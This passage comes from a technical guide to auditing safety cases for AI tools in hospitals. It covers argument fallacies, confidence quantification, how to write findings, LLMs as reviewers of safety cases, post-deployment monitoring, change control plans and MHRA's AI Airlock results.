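4. Seek defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step from one to the other.
5. Decide which of those doubts the evidence answers and which remain.
6. Grade each finding by its effect on the top claim.
7. Report the findings and a conclusion, and list anything the auditors could not examine.

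Auditors who have spent a week studying a safety argument may start to think in its categories, so it helps to ask nurses and radiologists about hazards early. In the prostate case, an outsider who had watched pathologists at work might well have named over-reliance before reading the list of eight hazards.

Few auditors have time to trace every claim with equal care. One reasonable compromise is to check the structure of the whole case, trace the two or three most severe hazards down to the raw data, and sample the other claims at random. The report should then name the claims that the auditors traced in full. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) applies a similar principle to the cases themselves, which should be "proportionate to the confidence required".

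At step 4, auditors can check several qualities listed in the notation's standard, including directness, dependency and robustness. Time stamps are more direct evidence of reading times than a survey in which radiologists say they read promptly. Two test reports that use the same radiologists' labels depend on each other, so a labelling mistake would spoil both. As for robustness, the X-ray tool flagged 291 of 300 collapsed lungs, and six more misses would have lowered its rate to exactly the claimed 95%.

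### Common faults in safety arguments

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined three published safety cases, two on air traffic and one on storing radioactive waste, and found bad reasoning in each. They combined five general lists of fallacies, removed those they thought unlikely in safety work, and sorted the remaining 33 into eight groups. A reviewer without training in logic can compare an argument with each group in turn. The medical examples in the table are hypothetical.

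| Group | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | "The tool finds every significant cancer", where "significant" means that the tool flagged it | The definition makes the claim true |
| Diversionary arguments | Forty pages on encryption under a claim about missed cancers | The bulk of the material hides a weak claim |
| Fallacious appeals | "Sixty hospitals already use it" | Other hospitals may be different, or equally careless |
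| Mathematical fallacies | "No misses in patients on blood thinners", after a test on 40 of them | The sample is too small |
| Unsupported assertions | "There are no other hazards, as staff have reported none" | Nobody looked for any |
| Anecdotal arguments | "In the pilot, a radiologist spotted the tool's mistake" | One success does not give a rate |
| Omission of key evidence | Separate tests of the model, the network and the staff | Nobody tested them together |
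| Linguistic fallacies | "Clinicians review the output" | It could mean every output or one in ten |

One of the air traffic cases has a fault that is easy to miss. Its authors claimed that flight crew training was well designed and gave four supporting statements, but three of these established only that somebody had specified part of the training. Similarly, attendance records from training on the prostate tool would be weak evidence that pathologists catch its errors.

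The other air traffic case was based on the claim that European airspace was safe because each region was safe, but it did not cover aircraft passing between regions. A hospital makes the same mistake if it tests its model, network and radiologists separately without checking what happens when a result arrives after the radiologist has closed the image.

Arguing from a lack of evidence is sometimes legitimate. Greenwell and colleagues accept it when someone has searched thoroughly for evidence against the claim and found none. "Staff reported no missed cases" is weak support if staff would not notice a miss. The support would be much stronger if two radiologists had reread 2,000 unflagged X-rays and found no collapsed lung.

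Two of the choices behind the taxonomy do not suit medical AI well. Greenwell and colleagues assumed that nobody writes a safety argument to deceive, but a supplier with a contract at stake may leave out a bad test result on purpose. They also dropped most causal fallacies as improbable, but hospitals often compare figures from before and after a change. If incident reports fell after a tool arrived, a safety argument may credit the tool with making care safer when a new reporting form could have caused the drop.

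A system may be safe even if the argument in its safety case contains a fallacy. Greenwell and colleagues judged only the form of the arguments, not whether the airspace or the waste store was safe. An auditor who finds a circular definition has shown that the safety case fails to support its claim, but needs other evidence to conclude that patients are in danger.

### Keeping track of doubts

Eliminative argumentation, a method that Goodenough and colleagues described in 2015, organises a safety case around doubts. The author writes down the reasons a claim might be false and tries to eliminate each one. Suppose the claim is that the X-ray tool flags at least 95% of collapsed lungs at Hospital H. There are three places to attack it:

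- The claim: "The tool missed 6 of 40 collapsed lungs in intensive care last winter."
- The evidence: "The radiologists who labelled the test images could see the tool's output."
- The step between them: "The test images came from fixed scanners, but the hospital uses portable ones for its sickest patients."

The answers can have defeaters too. If the hospital replies to the last doubt with a test on 50 portable X-rays, the auditor can ask whether 50 is enough.

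Users of the method sometimes express confidence as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified. A score of "nine of ten" is useful for reporting progress, because readers can see that one doubt is still open, but it is a poor measure of safety. An author who thought of three doubts and answered them all would score better than one who thought of 30 and answered 28.

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, adds a standard for when reviewers can stop. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) explains that reviewers first check the logic and the evidence, then challenge the argument with defeaters, and only then consider quantifying their confidence. They must refute each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt that poses negligible risk. The result should be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new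 information would change the assessment. Hospitals can rarely meet that standard for long, because their patients change with the seasons and their scanners get replaced, and either change could alter the assessment. An auditor can still use the standard by asking the hospital what it could learn in the next month that would change its assessment.

Assurance 2.0 also separates what a test measured from what the result means. For the X-ray tool, the measured claim is that it flagged 291 of 300 collapsed lungs, and the useful claim is that it flags at least 95% of collapsed lungs at Hospital H. A "sideclaim" records the conditions under which the first claim supports the second, such as the 300 images resembling the hospital's own. Bloomfield and Rushby say these conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt, so the auditor should read them before the test report.

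They also recommend asking how well the evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. The head CT tool from the earlier example missed none of 299 bleeds. A tool that misses one bleed in 1,000 would get this result 74% of the time, and a tool that misses one in 100 only 5% of the time, so the result is about 15 times as likely with the better tool. Six months without a complaint is much weaker evidence, because a bad tool may be almost as likely as a good one to go that long without a complaint.

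### Putting a number on confidence

The prostate safety case has five leaf claims. Suppose that an auditor finds evidence for all of them and is 95% confident in each. The confidence that all five are true depends on how they are related:

- If they are independent, it is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 77%.
- If nobody knows how they depend on one another, it could be as low as 1 − (5 × 0.05), or 75%, and as high as 95%.

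The low figure applies if no two claims are ever false together, and the high one if the five claims are always either all true or all false. Three of the leaf claims in the prostate case rely on trained and attentive pathologists, so if one of those were false, the others would probably be in doubt too. This link would put the answer above 77%, though it is hard to say how far. None of these figures includes the chance that the team overlooked a hazard, so the top claim could be false even if all five leaf claims were true.

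Confidence in the whole case falls as the number of claims grows. If an auditor is 95% sure of each of 100 independent leaf claims, the confidence that all of them are true is 0.6%. To be 95% sure that all are true, the auditor would have to be about 99.95% sure of each one, which is far more than anyone could justify for a claim about hospital staff.

Bloomfield and Rushby once used both the multiplication and the 75% calculation, but no longer recommend either for general use. Both give lower results as the argument gains levels, and take little account of how its parts fit together. For example, a claim might rest on one test in which the auditor has 95% confidence. If the supplier adds a second, different test of the same claim, also at 95%, multiplication lowers the figure to about 90%, although a second good result should increase confidence. In their new method, the auditor first works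 out why an argument has several sub-claims, and then chooses a formula to suit. The sub-claims may cover different circumstances or support the same point in different ways. The new method keeps the old calculation for some steps.

The best-known criticism of such methods came from NASA. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 proposals. They could reproduce the published examples for ten, but when they varied the inputs, they found implausible results for nine. Only two proposals came with any empirical assessment, and most of the rest relied on an example with a believable answer. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the techniques needed further validation before anyone recommended them as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service.

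A formula for confidence can mislead. One of the 12 techniques, by Denney, Pai and Habli, takes a weighted average of the confidence in lower claims. With equal weights, four claims at 100% and one at 0% average 80%, which looks fairly high. But if the claim at 0% is that the hospital attaches results to the right patient, the safety case has failed.

Supporters of expressing confidence as a number have answered in several ways. Rushby (2017) pointed out that engineers already do less assurance work where the risk is lower. The standard for aircraft software sets 71 objectives at its strictest level and 26 at its fourth, and without some measure of confidence, nobody knows how much confidence is lost by meeting fewer objectives. Hospitals face the same question when they spend less effort assessing a note-taking tool than one that looks for bleeding in the brain. *Assessing confidence in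 frontier AI safety cases* (2025) raises a related problem: a safety case's top claim is usually a yes-or-no statement, but developers often cannot make it without qualification.

Bloomfield and Rushby add that words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. They concede that numbers were similarly harmful before the Challenger disaster, when managers relied on risk estimates that ignored engineers' doubts about the seals. They answer Graydon and Holloway that the new method avoids the published counterexamples and is used only after the argument has passed a separate check of its logic. Checking the logic first is a real improvement, because an argument that fails never gets a score. But avoiding known counterexamples is a weak test, and Graydon and Holloway had asked for controlled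 experiments or historical studies.

For now, an auditor should not report a single percentage for the top claim, but should report measured quantities, such as miss rates, as numbers with intervals. If a client insists on a figure for overall confidence, "between 75% and 95%" is more honest than "77%", because the single figure depends on an unstated assumption of independence.

### Writing findings that people can act on

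A badly written finding might read:

> The evidence for timely reading of X-rays is insufficient. The hospital should strengthen this control. Priority: medium.

The head of radiology cannot tell from this which claim is in trouble, what the auditors looked at or how much improvement would be enough. A better version would be:

> Finding 4 (major). The safety case claims that radiologists read 80% of unflagged emergency X-rays within four hours. The auditors checked the time stamps of 400 such X-rays, chosen at random from September. Radiologists had read 285 of them (71%) in time: 240 of 300 on weekdays and 45 of 100 at weekends. If the tool misses ten collapsed lungs a year, as the safety case allows, about three of those patients will wait longer than four hours. The hospital's limit is two. The auditors did not check whether any patient came to harm. To close this finding, the hospital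 should arrange more weekend reading and show that radiologists read at least 336 of a new random sample of 400 in time. Otherwise, the medical director should accept the higher risk in writing. The head of radiology is responsible for this finding, which is due by 31 January.

The pass mark is 336 because a department whose true rate is below 80% could easily reach 320 of 400 by chance. At 336, or 84%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is just above 80%. The auditors also state in the finding what they left out, so that nobody can later quote it as proof that patients were or were not harmed.

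Three grades are enough for most audits, provided that each leads to a definite action:

| Grade | When to use it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Patients may be in danger now | The auditors tell the hospital the same day, and it decides whether to suspend the tool |
| Major | The top claim depends on a claim that the evidence contradicts or fails to support | The hospital fixes it, or a named director accepts the risk in writing |
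| Minor | The fault does not affect whether the top claim holds | The author corrects it in the next version |

A finding's grade should depend on how much it affects the top claim, not on how hard the problem is to fix. A missing page can be a major finding if it contained the only results for children.

In the overall conclusion, the auditors should distinguish unsupported claims from claims that the evidence contradicts. For example, the top claim of the published prostate case is unsupported, but this does not show that the tool is unsafe. At Hospital H, by contrast, the time stamps contradict the claim. The hospital and the manufacturer should have a chance to correct factual errors before the report is final. If they dispute a grade, the auditors can print the objection beside it.

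### Whether two auditors would agree

Greenwell and colleagues' study included a small test of agreement between reviewers, with rather discouraging results. Two of the researchers reviewed each safety case separately. In the air traffic case about spacing between aircraft, one marked 15 faults and the other 18, but only four were the same. All four were irrelevant reasons given in support of a claim. The reviewers marked 13 faults of other kinds between them and agreed on none of those.

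The totals make the disagreement look larger than it was, because the argument repeated the same faulty inference many times and one reviewer stopped marking it after the first few. The two reviewers also later agreed on which of their comments identified real faults, and both found the radioactive waste case the most convincing of the three. So reviewers may notice different faults but still agree on them once they are pointed out. Two reviewers and three safety cases are too few to settle the matter, but the result is a good reason to have two auditors read a safety case separately before they compare notes.

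The German project ExamAI considered whether assurance cases could become the basis for certifying AI. Its participants discussed the idea at a workshop with experts from industry, statutory accident insurers and standards bodies. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) favours the approach but reports several obstacles. One is that nobody had objective criteria to ensure that different auditors would always reach the same result, as they ideally should. One existing framework for automated vehicles describes how assessors should review a case but not when they should accept it.

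Guidelines also differ in how they structure the argument. Adler and Klaes would split the claim that a model is safe enough into two: that its dangerous failures are as rare as reasonably practicable, and that they are rarer than a fixed target. AMLAS arranges the argument by stages of development. An auditor who expected one structure could mark down a safety case that used the other, even if the evidence was the same. It would help if the audit contract named the guideline and the acceptance criteria.

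People who understand both safety assurance and data science are extremely rare, according to Adler and Klaes. A medical audit also needs clinical knowledge, so it will usually require a team. Adler and Klaes acknowledge that a checklist takes less reasoning and can be faster and cheaper, which partly explains why organisations with few experts prefer one.

The last obstacle is commercial secrecy. In a modular safety case, a supplier guarantees a property of its component as long as certain assumptions hold, and the manufacturer builds on that guarantee. The supplier can hide the reasoning behind it. Adler and Klaes point out that this has limits, because different organisations know different things and can find different counterarguments. For example, the supplier of a bleed-detection model might guarantee 95% sensitivity "on scans of adequate quality". A hospital radiographer would ask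 whether that includes scans of patients who move, but could not get the answer from the safety case if the definition is hidden. The auditor could ask to read the hidden part at the supplier's office under a confidentiality agreement. If the supplier refuses, the hospital's case should treat the guarantee as an unchecked assumption.

ExamAI recommended places to try out the approach on real systems, support for writing standards, and a change of culture that would bring AI developers and safety engineers together. These proposals are sensible but rest on expert discussion about industrial machinery. The project did not measure how often auditors disagree, and that rate could be different in healthcare.

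### Language models as authors and reviewers

Language models could perhaps ease the shortage of experts by writing or reviewing parts of a safety case. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, found 14 works on the subject. Seven used models to write arguments, six to suggest defeaters and four to turn parts of an argument into formal logic, with some overlap. Only eight described any study of how well this worked.

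Some of those studies tested the model on notation, such as whether a goal can have several sub-goals. The answers are in online manuals, so a good score is little evidence of the ability to argue that a system is safe. Others asked a model to reproduce work that people had already done. In one, a model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider, and human assessors judged that it had completely identified more than half of the known defeaters. However, many such examples came from small academic papers that the models may have seen in training. Graydon and Lehman found no evidence that the ability extended to full safety arguments in any field.

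Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reviewers of four published cases, including one for a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief. They asked for reviews based on the four stages in the notation's standard. Using different prompts and repeated runs, they collected 960 reviews, and one of the researchers scored each on scales from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

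The models' reviews were less useful than they seemed. With a worked example in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's criticisms of the arguments scored a near-perfect 1.1 for informativeness but a worse 3.0 for usefulness. In the pump's safety case, the claim that the design mitigates overinfusion had no supporting evidence. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini both identified this gap, but Gemini also wrongly reported missing evidence for the claim about underinfusion, apparently because the case used the same label for both claims. All four models missed some undeveloped claims, which a careful person could find by looking for the hollow diamonds that mark them.

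The models also rated each case's quality from 1 to 5, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was close to zero (Fleiss' kappa between −0.16 and 0.15). This measure overstates the disagreement because it counts a 2 against a 3 as full disagreement and tends to be low when most ratings are similar, as they were here. A more serious problem is that the researchers had no complete list of the faults in each case, so they could not calculate the share the models missed.

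All four models are now well behind the best available, and a current one would probably find more. But better models can still produce fluent text that has no basis. Graydon and Lehman give the example of a Google search about safety cases for "PES", presumably programmable electronic systems. The AI overview correctly listed claims, evidence and argument, then explained that personal protective equipment can include masks and gloves. Masks are obviously out of place there, but readers would have more trouble noticing that a well-phrased paragraph cites the wrong test report. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, a talk on whether AI would do any better, Bloomfield (2025) asks why he had preferred the "worse" safety report.

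Automation also means that people supervise the argument instead of writing it, and Graydon and Lehman call for experiments on how well people do that. Much of the value of writing a safety case comes from working out why the system is safe, and a developer who gets a finished draft in a minute may skip that work. If an auditor uses a model to check a case written by a similar model, the two models may share blind spots, as the models did on Wind and colleagues' riskiest radiology questions.

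At present, the safest way to use a model is to ask it for possible defeaters after the auditors have written their own list. Rejecting a bad suggestion takes a few minutes, and a good one may reveal a hazard that everybody missed. Graydon and Lehman suggest comparing this with a simpler alternative, a checklist of common defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) could serve as a starting point for that checklist.

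*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) is a review, focused on medical devices, of 90 papers published from 2023 to 2026 on language models in safety engineering. Only 14 of the papers concerned assurance cases or defeaters, and nine of those relied mainly on prompts, without a substantial store of documents for the model to consult. Few of the 90 dealt directly with medical devices. The review identified seven gaps, including weak links to sources, poor coverage of rare hazards and an unclear role for human experts.

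Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose that every hazard, cause or risk control in a model's output should be recorded with its source documents, its assumptions, who reviewed it and why they accepted it. They have outlined how to test this approach but have not yet reported results. An auditor can already apply the idea to any safety case written with a model's help, by picking 20 statements at random, opening the document cited for each, and checking whether it supports the statement. The auditor should also ask the person who approved each statement to explain it without looking at the text.

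## Auditing again after updates and changes in use

An audit tests a safety case against one version of a tool, one set of equipment and one way of working. If any of these changes, a claim the auditors accepted can become false without anyone editing the document. The hospital must therefore keep checking whether its claims still hold, and decide in advance which changes require another audit.

### How an accepted claim becomes false

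Drift, such as a change in the mix of patients, is one reason to audit again. The hypothetical head CT tool from the earlier calculations flags 95% of bleeds and wrongly flags 10% of other scans. If the hospital closes its trauma unit, patients with large bleeds from car crashes will go elsewhere. The remaining bleeds may be smaller and fainter, so the same software could miss a larger share of them. The share of scans that show a bleed might also halve, from 2% to 1%. The share of alarms that are real would then fall from 16% to about 9%, and staff might start to ignore the alarms.

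New equipment or software can suddenly change how an AI tool performs. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, describes a breast screening site that upgraded its mammography software. Because the upgrade altered the contrast and processing of the images, the AI tool's recall rate tripled and it flagged nearly half of all studies. An auditor who checked only the AI tool's version number would have missed the problem. The site had to set a new alarm threshold.

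In another of the College's examples, the AI tool itself changed. After an update to software that measures lung nodules on CT scans, the old and new versions disagreed about the number of nodules in 80% of audited cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to alter follow-up. The old test results no longer applied, but the audit compared the versions only with each other, so it could not show which was right. Products built on another company's language model carry the same risk, since that company may replace the model without notice.

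Staff may also use a tool on patients it was not designed for. The College gives a hypothetical case in which an emergency department uses AI to move abnormal head scans up the radiologist's list. A child with a bleed has a scan, but the tool does not prioritise it because the manufacturer designed the tool only for adults. The radiographer notices the abnormality but tells nobody, assuming the AI will flag it, and the report is several hours late.

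The tool's sensitivity in adults does not change, so a check on its accuracy would not reveal the problem. The false claim is that urgent scans reach the radiologist first. In the example, the department keeps the tool for adults and puts every child's head scan at the top of the list. This control is sensible, but it makes some adults wait longer, and the hospital should assess that new risk.

Finally, MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) warns that people tend to scrutinise a tool less as they get used to its being right. A safety case that relies on clinicians' review can therefore weaken over time if the tool is usually right.

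### Tying each claim to a measurement

The College recommends monitoring people (whether staff use the tool as intended), process (whether it handles all the right images promptly) and product (whether its findings are accurate). For a safety case, the hospital can also give each important claim a measurement, a threshold and a named person who acts when the result crosses the threshold. The thresholds below are examples for the head CT tool at a hospital that does 10,000 scans a year.

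| Claim | Measurement | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool flags 95% of bleeds | Misses among confirmed bleeds | 13 or more in 150 | The head of radiology stops using the tool to order the queue until someone has reviewed the misses |
| It leaves 90% of other scans unflagged | Share of all scans flagged each month | Above 15% or below 8% | The imaging manager looks for a scanner or software change that week |
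| It receives only adult scans | Patients' ages | One child's scan | The radiographer phones the radiologist, and the IT manager corrects the routing |
| Radiologists catch its misses | Known misses mixed into a reading session | A catch rate below the one in the safety case | The clinical safety officer recalculates the risk to patients |

A threshold should mark a change that matters to patients. MHRA found that developers could often detect a statistical change without knowing whether it was clinically important. Conversely, a hospital that looks only at a tool's average performance could overlook a run of bad weeks. Octopath, a tool that looks for cancer on pathology slides, had an average sensitivity of about 91%, just above its fixed threshold of 90%, but its results varied noticeably from week to week.

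Since October 2024, British regulations on medical radiation have also required care providers to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays and similar images. The inventory must include the current version and the year of its installation. In a few minutes, an auditor can compare this list with the versions named in the safety case.

### How long it takes to notice a decline

Suppose that the head CT tool's sensitivity falls from 95% to 90%. The change sounds small, but it doubles the number of missed bleeds, from 10 to 20 in every 10,000 scans. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. A standard formula gives the number of confirmed bleeds it needs:

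n = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) ÷ (0.95 − 0.90)]² ≈ 150

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. At a prevalence of 2%, the hospital needs about 7,500 scans to find 150 bleeds.

The formula is approximate, and misses come in whole numbers. With a limit of 13 misses in 150 bleeds, a tool that still flags 95% of bleeds would set off a false alarm about 4% of the time. A tool that had fallen to 90% would reach the limit about 75% of the time, so about one review in four would fail to detect the decline.

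A hospital that does 10,000 head scans a year would collect 150 bleeds in nine months, but one that does 1,500 would need five years. The supplier might issue several updates in that time, so the smaller hospital might never collect enough cases to judge any single version. Patients on blood thinners made up 40 of the 299 bleeds in the supplier's earlier test. If the proportion is the same in daily use, collecting 150 bleeds from this group alone would take about 56,000 scans. Collecting 150 cases of a condition that appears on one scan in 1,000 would take 150,000 scans.

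Small hospitals can still detect a large failure. If sensitivity fell to 80%, a rule that flags four or more misses in 27 bleeds would detect the drop about 82% of the time, and 27 bleeds take only 1,350 scans. To detect smaller declines, hospitals have to pool their results, with separate totals for each software version and type of scanner. They can also rerun a fixed set of old scans with known answers after every update. This quickly shows the effect of new software but can't detect a change in the patients.

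The share of scans that the tool flags is another quick measure, and it needs no confirmed diagnoses. The head CT tool now flags 11.7% of scans. If it began to flag 15% of scans without a bleed instead of 10%, the total would rise to 16.6%, and about 300 scans would probably be enough to detect the change. But the fall in sensitivity from 95% to 90% would reduce the number of flagged scans by only 10 in 10,000, lowering the total to 11.6%. A steady share of flagged scans is therefore almost no evidence that the tool still finds bleeds.

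### The radiologists' pneumothorax audit

The College's guidance includes a protocol for auditing a tool that looks for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. The audit begins in shadow mode, in which clinicians cannot see the tool's output. Reviewers compare the tool's findings with the radiologists' reports, and ideally an expert radiologist settles each disagreement. They then calculate the "enhanced detection rate", which is the number of collapsed lungs that the tool found and the original report missed, divided by all confirmed cases.

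Once clinicians can see the output, the department repeats the audit. It also checks whether emergency doctors recognised the collapsed lung before the radiology report arrived. This is evidence about benefit, because a correct flag helps only if it leads doctors to recognise the collapsed lung earlier.

In the College's example, disagreement between the tool and the radiologists rises from 3% to 8% over two audits. The College suggests that this could prompt a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring until someone understands the cause. How seriously to take the rise depends on how many cases each audit covered. An increase from three disagreements to eight could easily be chance if each audit covered 100 cases, but an increase from 12 to 32 in audits of 400 cases almost certainly would not be.

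The method counts an X-ray as a true negative if neither the tool nor the report identifies a collapsed lung. If both missed a collapsed lung, the audit would record the tool's miss as a correct result and overstate its sensitivity. A second radiologist could reread a random sample of these X-rays to estimate how often this happens. The College also offers a simpler audit that reviews only the X-rays the tool flagged. That measures the share of alarms that are real, but not how many collapsed lungs the tool misses.

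A fall in disagreement needs investigating too. The tool may have improved, or radiologists may have begun to accept its answers without looking carefully.

### Change plans agreed in advance

A manufacturer may need a new assessment for each significant change to a certified device. This is slow for an AI tool that needs regular retraining, and patients may have to wait for a fix to a known fault. A predetermined change control plan is an advance agreement with a regulator on which model updates the manufacturer may make and how it will check each one. US law has allowed such plans since the end of 2022.

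Great Britain has been preparing to follow, and MHRA (2026) published draft regulations on 8 May. According to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*, a manufacturer could make any change within its plan without full recertification if an approved body had first approved the plan and the manufacturer had included it in the device's technical documentation. The draft provisions do not cover the lowest class of device. An auditor should check whether the regulations are in force before treating a British plan as official permission.

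MHRA's Airlock report lists what a plan should contain, including the permitted changes, the evidence each one needs, acceptance thresholds, version control and a way to go back to the old version. For the head CT tool, an auditor could ask:

- Are the limits clear? "Retrain on more adult scans from the same scanner models" sets a limit, while "improve performance" would allow almost anything.
- Did the manufacturer fix the pass mark and the number of bleeds before it tested the update?
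- Does it compare each update with the version that the approved body assessed? If it compares each one only with the last, five updates that each lose one percentage point could all pass, and sensitivity would fall from 95% to 90%.
- Can the hospital restore the old version, and has anyone tried?
- Will the hospital hear about an update in time to test it on its own scanners?

Even when an update falls within an approved plan, the hospital still has to check the claims in its own safety case.

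### What the AI Airlock found

Phase 2 of the AI Airlock, MHRA's programme for testing device rules on real products, ran from April 2025 to March 2026. MHRA chose seven products from 51 applications and studied three problems: intended purpose, change plans with monitoring, and the performance of AI used in laboratory diagnosis. Regulators, clinicians and other experts discussed all seven products in workshops. The developers of three products also ran further tests, none of which affected patients' care. They wrote up their own results in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), so the evidence is not independent.

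One product was the AI scribe made by Tortus AI. The company looked for passages in clinical notes that the consultation did not support, then had a language model judge whether each could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. The company called such passages "scope drift". Across 580 real consultations, 39% of notes contained scope drift with two safeguards off and 20% with both on. A filter that removes invented content accounted for the improvement. The other safeguard, which blocks instructions beyond the product's purpose, worked in laboratory tests full of such instructions but had no significant effect in real consultations, probably because few users tried to misuse the product.

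MHRA concludes that a generative model can go outside its intended purpose if nothing restrains it, and that manufacturers should maintain the intended purpose throughout a product's life. The conclusion is reasonable, but the study's measure is loose. In one published example, the note recorded advice to seek help if symptoms worsened, which nobody had given. This false record could cause harm, but the scribe was not diagnosing patients. The study also compared safeguards over a short period, so despite the word "drift", it did not show that the product had changed over time.

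NHS England tested a change plan for Safe Summarisation, a tool that condenses hospital notes. It replaced the underlying model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ran both on synthetic notes. The new summaries were more complete and more concise but less readable. The team's criteria required that no measure get significantly worse, so the new model appears to have failed the test. The case study instead presents the result as evidence that monitoring can detect a change of model, and leaves people to judge what the lower readability means. Human judgement is necessary, but a plan should specify who decides and whether to delay the update until they have decided.

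Halfway through a four-week period, the team also added an invented disease to the notes to test the monitoring, which failed to detect the change. The summarising model could infer roughly what the disease was from the symptoms around it, and the model that scored the summaries had no more information about the disease than the summariser did. The scores fell only after the team removed the symptoms and other context. NHS England concluded that monitoring the incoming notes and getting quick feedback from users would work better. This is a good reason for auditors not to accept one language model's scores as the only check on another.

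A related project measured how much clinicians edited each summary before accepting it. Less editing could mean that the summaries had improved or that clinicians had stopped reading them closely. A hospital can tell these two explanations apart by inserting known errors into practice summaries and counting how many clinicians catch.

Eye2Gene was one of two other products that showed how hard it is to set the limits of a plan. It uses retinal scans to look for inherited eye disease and predict the gene responsible. Its screening model was 93% accurate in an independent test, but the draft plan treated anything from 70% to 98% as acceptable, so accuracy could have fallen by 23 percentage points without crossing the limit. Workshop participants said the plan needed much more detail. Monitoring the gene predictions is also difficult because genetic tests are inconclusive in over 40% of these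 cases, often leaving no known answer to compare the predictions with.

One question about DeepX AI, which helps clinicians triage skin lesions, was whether a change plan could allow the developer to reduce or remove clinicians' confirmation of its results. This would weaken or remove a safeguard even if the model stayed the same. MHRA therefore recommends judging a change by its effect on the tool's purpose, its users and the risk to patients, as well as by its technical type. It also wants change plans linked to monitoring, so that an update can be paused if the tool performs poorly in use.

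### Evidence for staged authorisation

The National Commission recommended staged authorisation, which would make this kind of evidence part of a product's route to market. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* compares this approach to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a new product could start with healthcare providers that had shown they were ready for AI. These providers would use extra risk controls and gather evidence towards full authorisation.

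A safety case could follow the same stages. At first, the head CT tool's makers might claim only that it is safe enough in three named hospitals where a radiologist reads every scan within an hour. If each hospital does 10,000 scans a year, the three would find about 600 bleeds a year, enough to detect a fall in sensitivity to 90% within about three months. The makers could then use the results to argue for giving radiologists more than an hour to read each scan, or for using the tool in more hospitals.

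Each stage would need its own argument. Results from three well-staffed hospitals may not apply to a small one with a single radiologist on call. If a radiologist reads every scan within an hour, a missed flag does little harm, so a good safety record at that stage would be weak evidence of safety at a hospital where unflagged scans wait until morning. An auditor should check that the evidence from one stage supports the claims for the next, especially when the next stage removes a control.

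### When to reopen the case

The auditor uses the structure of the argument to decide how much to audit again. They find every claim that depends on what changed, then trace the higher claims those support. If the change affects the top claim or its context, the whole case needs another audit.

| What happened | What to reopen |
|---|---|
| New scanner or imaging software | Claims about accuracy and false alarms on those images, and about the time staff spend on alarms |
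| Model update within an approved plan | Accuracy claims, and the claim that clinicians catch the tool's errors |
| A measurement crosses its threshold | That claim and every claim above it |
| An incident that fits no hazard in the log | The search for hazards, then any part of the argument that the new hazard affects |
| A new patient group or intended purpose | The whole case |
| Clinicians no longer confirm the output | The whole case |
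| A different underlying model, outside any agreed plan | The whole case |

An update can change how staff behave even if it makes the tool more accurate, so the second row includes clinicians. If the new version misses fewer bleeds, the bleeds it still misses may be the faint ones that radiologists also find hard to see.

Small changes can add up without any of them triggering a full audit. In an Airlock workshop on Numan's weight-loss products, participants found that individually low-risk features could together make a wellness product look like a medical device. The hospital should therefore set a date for a complete review, perhaps every two years for a tool that affects urgent care, and compare the current system with the one originally audited.

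During a partial audit, the hospital also has to decide whether to keep using the tool. If the scanner software changed yesterday and nobody knows the new miss rate, radiologists can go back to reading scans in the order they used before the tool arrived, until the miss rate has been measured on the fixed set of test scans and a sample of new ones. The safety case should name the person who can make that decision at night or at weekends.

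## How well argument-based assurance works

Safety cases take scarce staff time to write and audit, and most of the evidence on whether they make patients safer or help auditors find faults consists of case studies and expert opinion. The closest look at hospitals is *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which follows the first documented attempt to write safety cases for clinical pathways, the steps in a patient's care for a particular problem. The staff had to do much the same work as anyone writing a deployer's safety case, although the study was not about AI.

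### Safety cases in nine NHS hospitals

Eight hospital sites, seven in England and one in Scotland, took part in the first phase of the programme, Safer Clinical Systems, from 2011 to 2014. Five of them and one new site took part in the second phase, which ran until 2016. Each site formed a clinical team and chose a problem, such as prescribing errors, handover between day and night staff, or slow treatment of sepsis. The teams mapped the care pathway, looked for hazards with methods borrowed from other industries, and wrote up the hazards and controls as a safety case. The main readers were each hospital's own executives and board, since no regulator had asked for the documents.

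The researchers conducted 143 interviews, 128 with team members and programme leaders and 15 with senior hospital leaders. They also observed the sites for more than 850 hours and analysed 13 of the 14 expected safety cases. One site in the second phase struggled with the programme and never produced its safety case.

| Content of the safety cases | Median | Range | Cases with data |
|---|---|---|---|
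| Pages, without summary and appendices | 20 | 14–40 | 13 |
| Pages in the whole document | 43 | 14–360 | 13 |
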